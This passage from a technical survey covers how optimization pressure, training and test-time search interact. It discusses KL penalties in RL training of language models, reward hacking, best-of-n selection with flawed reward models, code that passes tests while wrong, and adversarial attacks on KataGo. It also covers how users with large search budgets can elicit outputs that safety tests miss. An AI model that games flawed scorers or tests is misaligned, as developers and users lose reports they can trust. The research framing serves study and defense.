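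Training on instructions instead made the models less likely to solve maths problems, even with repeated attempts. Most of the change was at the start of the answer. On AIME problems, the difference between the base and trained models' predictions was 10 to 107 times as large for the first token as for tokens in the body of the answer.

The instruction-trained models' most likely first token for a maths problem was "Answer", whereas the maths-trained models tended to open with step-by-step reasoning. The two base models had given "Answer" average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%. When the researchers forced the instruction-trained models to begin as the base model would, or with step-by-step reasoning, best@32 in mathematics rose. The models had kept much of their mathematical ability but rarely began their answers in a way that used it. Changing a single token can therefore redirect the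 whole answer while leaving most later token choices almost unchanged.

A KL penalty helped only partly. The researchers trained a maths model further on instructions, using four penalty strengths, including zero. Weak penalties delayed the loss of mathematical accuracy but did not prevent it. The strongest penalty largely prevented the loss but allowed the smallest improvement in following instructions.

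This narrowing can also limit later training. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all attempts succeed or all fail. When Wei and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model further on mathematics, the share of prompts with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6% in 20 steps. They ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures may not repeat.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

The penalty is still a common safeguard against reward hacking in training on learned rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

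Many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. The influential *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, combines a verifier with several changes to GRPO. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) use DAPO's objective without a KL term, and the main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set the penalty to zero. These are research projects, and leading laboratories often keep such details secret.

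In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001). They argue that dropping it suits models with no earlier fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already reason at length. They found that the penalty stabilized training and kept the model's outputs varied. In a test by Yue and colleagues, however, a penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The two teams used different starting models and lengths of training, so neither result settles whether a penalty preserves variety.

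A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 is also too small to restrict the final policy much. For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier limit of exp(1/β) on the growth of an output's probability is e^10,000, which rules out nothing in practice. A penalty this weak can still affect the course of training, which may be why it helped.

The NVIDIA team also periodically reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy, because the KL penalty had begun to block progress. Ackermann and colleagues, who tested the same method, note that if every stage reaches its best policy, i stages give the same result as training against the original reference with a penalty 1/i as strong. In their experiments, resets worked better than gradually weakening the penalty, and they attribute this to staying near policies that had recently scored well. Training can therefore use a KL penalty throughout without setting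 a fixed limit on how far the model moves from the original.

### Limits other than a penalty

Clipping, the limit on each round's update described earlier, slows the growth of rare tokens most. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% probability can rise to about 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, and NVIDIA's recipe raises it to 40%, so that rare tokens can become more likely faster. If a token's probability grew by the maximum every round, it would go from 1% to 50% in 22 rounds under the usual limit, 16 under DAPO's and 12 under NVIDIA's.

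*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* gives the practical reason for this change. The looser limit allows a larger update towards a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test. It also allows a larger update towards a rare exploit that passes every test.

Early stopping limits the number of updates, whatever their direction, so training for longer removes the limit. Early stopping needs no reference model, but as in the cleaning robot example, the training reward alone doesn't show when to stop.

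Learning only from the model's own samples limits which outputs training can reinforce, but this limit weakens as the number of samples grows.

### How rare an output training can find

The base model could already produce nearly any answer, so a more useful question is how often an output has to appear before training reinforces it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models that played text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the original training games showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO and no KL penalty.

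When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions, most runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when it appeared in one in 232 decisions.

The best predictor of learning to switch was the expected number of *successful groups*, meaning sets of attempts at the same problem in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning this was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

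*DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 problems per round. At that rate, 35 groups containing the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier would take roughly 4,300 rounds to collect, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. An exploit that appeared once in a billion answers would take more than four million rounds. The threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and varies with the training recipe, so the figures for a large model could be very different. The calculation also assumes that the exploit's frequency stays constant until the model learns it. Training could make the exploit rarer, as it did with the hammer, or more common if smaller steps towards it also earn rewards.

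A model can learn an exploit on some kinds of task and then use it on others. In most of the successful puzzle runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine rules tested. In one run, its probability of switching for one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative tool for that rule during training.

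## Trading training compute for search at decision time

A trained model can become a stronger optimizer without further training through *test-time search*, which means generating and comparing more options before each decision. The clearest measurements of its value come from board games and poker, because researchers can run the same trained system with and without search.

### How tree search works

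A Go player has up to 362 possible moves at each turn, including a pass, so no program can examine every continuation to the end of the game. *Monte Carlo tree search* examines a small part of the tree of continuations and concentrates on the moves that look best so far.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The program has one neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, P. The value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, estimates how the game will end. The search repeats a cycle of four steps, called a simulation:

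1. Select a path. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each turn until the path reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expand the tree by adding that position, along with the policy's probabilities for the moves available there.
3. Evaluate the new position with the network's value estimate.
4. Back up the result. For every move on the path, add one to its visit count, N, and update Q, the average value of the positions reached through it.

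The score in the first step is

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all moves from the same position and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have worked well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. When the simulations end, the program plays the most visited move.

Here is an invented example after 100 simulations, with c set to 1:

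| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.09 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The next simulation tries B. If it reaches a bad position, worth −0.78, B's average falls to 0.47 and its score drops just below A's, so the following simulation returns to A.

The learned policy narrows the search. If it gives a fourth move a probability of 0.001 and that move is still untried, the move's Q is zero and its score after 100 simulations is only 0.01. The score would take about 250,000 simulations to reach 0.5. The learned value makes the search shallower, because AlphaGo Zero stops at the new position and uses the network's estimate. Earlier programs evaluated a position by playing simulated games from it to the end.

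AlphaGo Zero combines learning with search, but its search is far from exhaustive. During training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, each adding at most one position to the search tree. By comparison, the first move and reply in a game of Go can be played in about 130,000 ways.

### How far the search moves from the policy

The policy is a reference point for each search, somewhat like the base model in KL-penalized training. A short search mostly considers moves to which the policy gives high probability. As simulations accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the average values matter more, so a longer search can more easily choose a different move from the one the policy ranks highest.

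Training then changes the policy that the search starts from. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and after each round its network learned to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search had chosen. The next search started from this better network. So even if each search stays fairly close to its current policy, repeatedly training on the results can move the policy far from the original.

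AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, its network predicted 49.0% of professional players' moves in one test set, compared with 54.3% for a similar network trained on human games. Yet AlphaGo Zero had beaten the human-trained program within the first 24 hours. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals hadn't known.

### Measurements from Go and chess

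Silver and colleagues measured strength with Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the network alone was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the version with search would be favoured to win by about 200,000 to one. Strength can keep rising as search increases. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of the same approach, doubling the number of search simulations still added about 200 points to the fully trained model.

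Chess programs can play very well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how good each move is. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. They also ran a tournament between programs:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
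|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2,935 |

Using 400 simulations per move added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Comparisons between programs are less reliable because the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive. The table's "without search" versions still scored every legal move, usually about 30, and chose the best, which is an argmax search over a very short list.

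The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained got much of its skill from earlier search. Its training data contained 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The network learned to approximate these evaluations with little computation, but it didn't fully match Stockfish. As of 2025, the strongest chess engine still relied on search, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

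### Search in poker

Poker is harder to search because players can't see each other's cards. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em also has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program that starts with a *blueprint*, a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. During play, the program works out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it has reached.

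They tested this on three smaller poker games. The figures measure how much a perfect opponent could gain from the strategy's mistakes, in thousandths of a standard forced bet per hand, so lower is better. The coarse blueprint sorted hands into 200 groups. The fine one used 30,000 groups in the first two games and 20,000 in the third.

| Game | Coarse blueprint | Fine blueprint | Coarse blueprint with search |
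|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 | 113.3 |

In the first two games, search helped almost as much as making the blueprint 150 times finer. In the third, it helped far more than making the blueprint 100 times finer.

Search can also make play worse if it starts from a false assumption. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which one player sees a coin toss. She can sell the coin, which gains her 50 cents on average if it is heads and loses her 50 cents if it is tails, or she can bet a dollar that her opponent won't guess the side. Suppose that in the blueprint, she bets 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. A search that uses these figures calculates that a bet means heads 60% of the time, so it always guesses heads. She can then bet only with tails and sell every head,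 gaining an average of 75 cents per game. If the search instead guessed heads a quarter of the time, she could not average more than zero.

This naive kind of search improved play in eight of the nine poker tests. In the ninth, it raised the strategy's exploitability almost tenfold, from 41 to 397. Brown and Sandholm's safer methods avoid this by considering what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier.

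The poker program Claudico lost to four top professionals in 2015. Its successor, Libratus, added real-time search and beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls this search the key breakthrough. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which took too much computation to do in the first half. The paper's method stops early and substitutes estimated values, as AlphaGo Zero does, but it needs several estimates for each stopping point because the opponent might continue in different ways.

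### The exchange rate

If training and search both improve play, more of one should make up for less of the other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models and varied their searches from 1 to 512 positions. On a nine-by-nine board, a model with ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

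Suppose a Hex program costs $1,000 to train and needs $2.25 of search per move to reach a certain standard. At Jones's exchange rate, these three programs would play equally well:

| Training cost | Search cost per move | Total cost of 1,000 moves | Total cost of 1 million moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2.25 | $3,250 | $2,251,000 |
| $10,000 | $0.15 | $10,150 | $160,000 |
| $100,000 | $0.01 | $100,010 | $110,000 |

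Search is a better use of money than more training for someone who needs only a few very good moves, but not for a company that expects to need a million. With $2.25 of search per move, the cheapest program plays as well as one that cost 100 times as much to train.

Jones was surprised that so little search compute could replace training compute. His explanation is that search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

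The trade between training and search also has limits. More training can't reduce the search below a single position. Each model's strength levelled off as its search grew, so extra search could make up for poor training only up to a point.

Estimates from other fields are similar. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites a 2023 analysis in which Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques and found that each could cut compute roughly tenfold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that a tenfold increase in compute at the time of use often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Epoch AI adds that the trade works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, before returns diminish.

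MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from language models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to Jones's figure for Hex. The ratio of inference compute may be smaller, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less compute per token.

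### From games to language models

The methods for Go and poker depended on the structure of each game. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview with the poker researcher, Brown said that a general way to use extra computation at decision time could bring huge gains, but that nobody yet had one for language models.

One simple method is to sample many answers and take the most common. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture given after he joined OpenAI, Brown (2026) notes that this raised the score of Minerva, an early mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test. The gains stopped before 100 samples. In his notes on the lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu explains that the samples often share mistakes and that the right answer may not be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples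 makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

A verifier can select a correct answer that only a minority of samples reach. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) studied searches guided by a model that scored individual reasoning steps, as well as methods that adapted the language model's answers to each prompt. The best method depended on the question's difficulty, and choosing it accordingly used the extra compute more than four times as efficiently as best-of-n sampling. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, spending extra compute this way let it beat a model 14 times its size given the same total compute.

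Reasoning models also spend extra compute by writing a longer chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both rose during training. Brown says the time models spend on a problem has grown from seconds with OpenAI's o1 to minutes with o3 and hours with a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, software that coordinates many model calls could keep working for days or weeks.

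A long chain of thought can build on its earlier steps, but the model has to write it one token at a time. Parallel samples are faster but often repeat the same work. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 500 maths problems with a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but majority voting over parallel samples could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

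Explicit tree search has been less successful in language models than in Go. In a 2025 Latent Space interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a host mentions that DeepSeek didn't find Monte Carlo tree search very useful. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at each step, and judging a half-finished argument is much harder than judging a Go position. But a reasoning model can propose an approach, check it and abandon it within a single chain of thought, so it can search without a separate tree-building program.

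### Where extra compute stops paying

Thinking longer barely helps a model answer some questions. Brown gives the example of a person's date of birth. A model without web access has either memorized the date or not, and if it hasn't, thinking longer can produce at best an educated guess.

The model also has to be good enough already for search to help much. Brown thinks that training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to reason at length would have achieved almost nothing. Likewise, the small model in the 2024 study beat the larger one only on problems that the small model could already solve some of the time.

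How strictly the original model limits the search is disputed. In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 interview from The Transcript Desk, François Chaubard imagines a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow sorting method. He argues that no amount of thinking would lead it to the much faster merge sort. Brown agrees that such a model would probably get stuck. But if it had any chance of producing merge sort, someone could recognise the improvement by timing it. More varied training makes such discoveries more likely, and a policy that favours promising ideas makes them faster.

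This suggests that extra search helps as long as the model has a realistic chance of producing something better and the scorer can identify it. Drawing more samples raises that chance but doesn't improve the scorer, and if the scorer is flawed, further search can make the results worse.

Money and time set practical limits too. Brown points out that if a model thinks for three weeks, testing it takes at least three weeks, which slows the research needed to improve it. Some tasks depend on events that no computer can speed up. For example, researchers testing whether a drug extends people's lives have to wait to see how long patients live.

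### A stronger optimizer with the same weights

The limits on training described in earlier sections don't restrict search after training. Even if a developer uses small steps, a strong KL penalty and early stopping, a user can draw a million answers from the finished model and keep the one that scores best. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, this moves the output distribution up to about 12.8 nats from the trained policy without changing any weights. The user also chooses the scorer, so the search can optimize for an objective that the developer never trained for or tested.

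Suppose a dangerous output appears once in a million attempts and each attempt costs one cent. A safety test with a budget of $100 has about a 1% chance of producing it. A user who spends $10,000 has a 63% chance, and one who spends $10 million should expect to get it about a thousand times. If the user's scorer ranks that output highest, the search will select it whenever it appears.

Brown argues that actual safety tests have this weakness. He says they typically spend less than $100 on each task, whereas a determined government could spend $10 million. In the 2026 interview, he and Chaubard discuss a company that caps its model at $10 of computation per query. A user who spends $1,000 linking many queries together effectively has a more capable model than the one the company released. This mattered little with GPT-3, because a thousand linked queries weren't much better than one, but it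 matters more as models improve. Brown recommends that developers measure performance at several budgets and project the results to larger ones. These projections may miss a sudden improvement, but a single score at a low budget doesn't show how much more search would help.

The cost of a given amount of search also falls. Brown suggests that using a capability might cost $1 million today and $100 next year, so expensive tests can give early warning of what will soon be cheap. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

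Developers can feed the results of search back into training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of cheaper search depend heavily on whether companies use it mainly to serve customers or to train better models internally. When a company uses search to answer a customer, it improves one answer and pays for the search each time. If it trains on the results instead, the next model's first guess can be as good as the previous model's answer after careful search, and the next search starts from that guess.

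## When more search finds the scorer's errors

In machine translation, researchers have compared an exact search for a real system's highest-scoring output with the narrow search that people normally used. The narrow search gave far better translations because it usually failed to find that output.

### The highest-scoring translation

A neural translation model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. The most probable translation is usually sought with *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the best few partial ones at each step.

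In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They couldn't check every option one by one, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 pieces than atoms in the observable universe. But adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one.

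For 51.8% of the sentences, it was the empty string. The last column below gives BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations.

| Search method | How often it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search keeping 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A rough calculation shows how an empty string can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose that each word in a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, because other wordings would also fit. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.08%, which is lower than that of an empty string with a probability of 0.1%. For a 40-word translation, the probability falls below one in a million. In the experiment, the empty string was the most probable output for almost all sentences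 longer than 40 tokens. Beam search would rarely find it, because stopping immediately is much less likely than most first words.

Widening the beam made translations worse well before the search became exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes a test in which BLEU peaked with a beam of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. A common fix is to divide each translation's score by its length. With this change, exact search was no longer harmful, but it still brought no improvement, scoring 36.4 on a subset of the sentences while an ordinary beam of 10 scored 37.0.

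This supports the critics' claim that limited search can protect a system from its scorer's errors. But the protection was accidental, and the huge number of options didn't guarantee it, because once someone discovered the right shortcut, the system could find the exact optimum.

### What best-of-n sampling selects

Language models more often search by best-of-n sampling, in which *n* sets the width of the search. To see how far this moves the outputs from the base model, let u be the share of the base model's outputs that a given output beats. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is

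∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 samples this gives the 5.9 nats mentioned earlier. The calculation assumes that no two outputs tie and that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper limit. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large the number of samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 samples and a δ of one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore more accurate for long replies than for yes-or-no answers.

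Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With 1,000 samples, the one-in-a-million exploit has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being the final answer. A reinforcement learning policy with the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, could produce it about 48% of the time. But best-of-n's cap rises with the number of samples. With a million samples, as in the earlier example of a user who spends $10,000, the exploit will probably be chosen if it has the highest score.

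### Choosing answers with a learned reward model

Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the selected answer falls short of a good comparison policy by at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε) / n + ε√n

Here C is larger when good answers are rarer under the base model, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make the answers with the largest errors up to n times as common, which multiplies the average squared error by up to n. With ε at 0.01, the winning answer's average error could be as high as 0.1 with 100 samples and 1 with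 10,000, where 1 is the full range of the reward.

This is a worst case, and real reward models vary widely. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer each of a set of school-level maths problems 8,192 times, and used four reward models to choose among the answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer. The last column is for a more cautious selection method, explained later in this section.

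| Reward model's parameters | Best of 8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, 8,192 attempts gave worse results than one, but the same search was clearly worthwhile with the strongest. The number of attempts therefore doesn't determine whether a search is harmful, even when the language model and the problems stay the same.

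### Retrying until an answer passes

Some scorers only pass or fail an answer. For example, programmers can have a model rewrite its code until it passes a set of tests. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at some task are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. The first program to pass will be correct two-thirds of the time, however many attempts it takes. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will do better than that.

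Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of ceiling on two sets of coding tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs really worked. Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

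On any one task, retrying doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong, but across many tasks that share can rise. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where false passes are more common. Suppose that on a hard task 1% of programs are correct and 4% are wrong but pass, so four out of five accepted programs are wrong. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses four, accepting a program loses three points on average, and it would be better to give up.

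Stroebl and colleagues found that at this ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing were free. When mistakes were less harmful, some models could benefit from many more attempts. People wrote the tests, so the results may differ when a language model writes them.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

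A robot can plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of its actions. The planner compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. A sequence may be chosen because it is good or because the world model overrates it. Researchers call the second case *model exploitation*.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the current plan after every round. In one task, a simulated agent had to move through a door between two rooms. The planner tried 300 sequences of actions in each round, kept the 30 with the best predictions, and generated the next 300 from those. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result improved throughout. In some cases the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent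 ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

The problem was common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In four others, the failure rate was at most 8%, and in the remaining two it was zero.

Keeping each action within the range of the training data only partly helped, because a series of ordinary actions could also lead to wrong predictions. In the door task, it reduced these losses from 52% to 37%. The predictions were almost useless for spotting bad plans, since the planner had selected all the final plans for looking successful. Much of the error in this task came from training labels that didn't match the images. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, the model reached 82%.

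Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found a milder effect on average. Their simulated robot generated short candidate sequences of actions, and a second simulator chose among them by predicting progress and safety. Even when the researchers deliberately added errors to the second simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion across 60 tasks from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, the rate rose to 49.8%.

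Some tasks had large failures that the average doesn't show. In one task that involved handing over a soda, success fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, though the researchers made only ten attempts at each setting and highlighted this task because the effect was strong. A safety filter didn't solve the problem. When the researchers allowed only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The filter could remove only the dangers that the simulator predicted, so a wider search found more actions whose dangers it had missed.

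### Shorter predictions

Errors in a world model also build up over time. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a 15-step prediction has an 86% chance of being right throughout. The chance falls to 13% for 200 steps and to less than 1% for 500.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (*When to Trust Your Model*, 2019) therefore trained policies on many short predictions instead of a few long ones. Each prediction, or *rollout*, began from a situation the agent had actually encountered. They also trained several world models on different samples of the data and picked one at random for each step, which makes it harder for a policy to benefit from one model's mistakes.

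In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the best method gradually lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15. Using a single step throughout kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. The models' predicted rewards for the trained policy closely matched the real ones. In other tasks the models tended to underestimate the rewards, which is the opposite of what exploitation would produce.

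This safeguard didn't make learning slow. With it, a simulated four-legged robot did as well after 300,000 real steps as it did after three million with a leading method that had no world model. A fixed rollout length is still crude, because a model may be accurate for 50 steps in one place and wrong after two in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead stops each rollout when it reaches a region where the model is uncertain.

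### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Deeper search can correct some of a scorer's errors, but it may take an impractical amount of computing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses the kind of tree search described earlier. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The same adversary lost to amateurs.

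| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 positions per move. At ten million, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, and the adversary still won most games. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The improvement is probably slow because KataGo's network evaluates every position the search reaches, and it misjudges many positions with such rings. The search can correct the mistake by looking ahead as far as the capture, but until then it mostly relies on the same faulty evaluation.

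KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained a new adversary that used a slightly different ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either.

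Unlike ordinary opponents, these attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. But an optimizer that trains against a reward model has similar access. The Go results suggest that removing known exploits may leave many similar ones, even in a system superhuman in normal play.

### Softer selection

One remedy is to stop always choosing the top-scoring option. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and then chooses among them at random, giving each a probability proportional to

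exp(score / T)

A small T makes the choice nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n, while a large T makes it almost uniform. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) show that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs move, stays below 1/T however many samples the system draws. They found that softening helps most when the scorer is poor.

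As the number of samples grows, soft best-of-n approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, with T in place of β. A rare exploit can therefore still dominate the selected outputs if T is too small. In the robot experiments, softer selection raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with one kind of simulator error, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with another, and the best setting varied.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

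The cautious method that Huang and colleagues tested gives an output a probability proportional to

base probability × max(0, score − λ)

where the method sets the cutoff λ from a sample of scores. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its score above the cutoff, instead of exponentially. A separate setting limits how much more likely any output can become, so drawing more samples no longer strengthens the optimization. Huang and colleagues prove that performance can't fall below a certain level as n increases, though the level depends on the quality of the reward model.

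In the earlier table, the cautious method turned a 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain with the weakest reward model, but made almost no difference with the two strongest. Replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest helped far more than using the cautious method. The researchers reported results for the cautious method at its best setting in each case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives another variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking when the aim is to beat the base model's answers as often as possible.

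In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lowered the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each score. On school-level maths problems, accuracy with the ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

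Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did nearly as well as the combined method, ending at 80.3%. On a set of harder reasoning problems it did much better, ending at 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined method and 1.7% for the ordinary reward model. The reward model was so unreliable in these tests that much of the benefit came from relying on it less. Penalizing unusual answers would also lead to worse choices when the best answer is unusual.

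### Checking predictions another way

Tian and colleagues added a check to their planner without correcting the world model's errors. A small network inferred the movement behind each change in the world model's predicted states, and the planner penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred movements. With the check, success on the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer across the tasks they tested.

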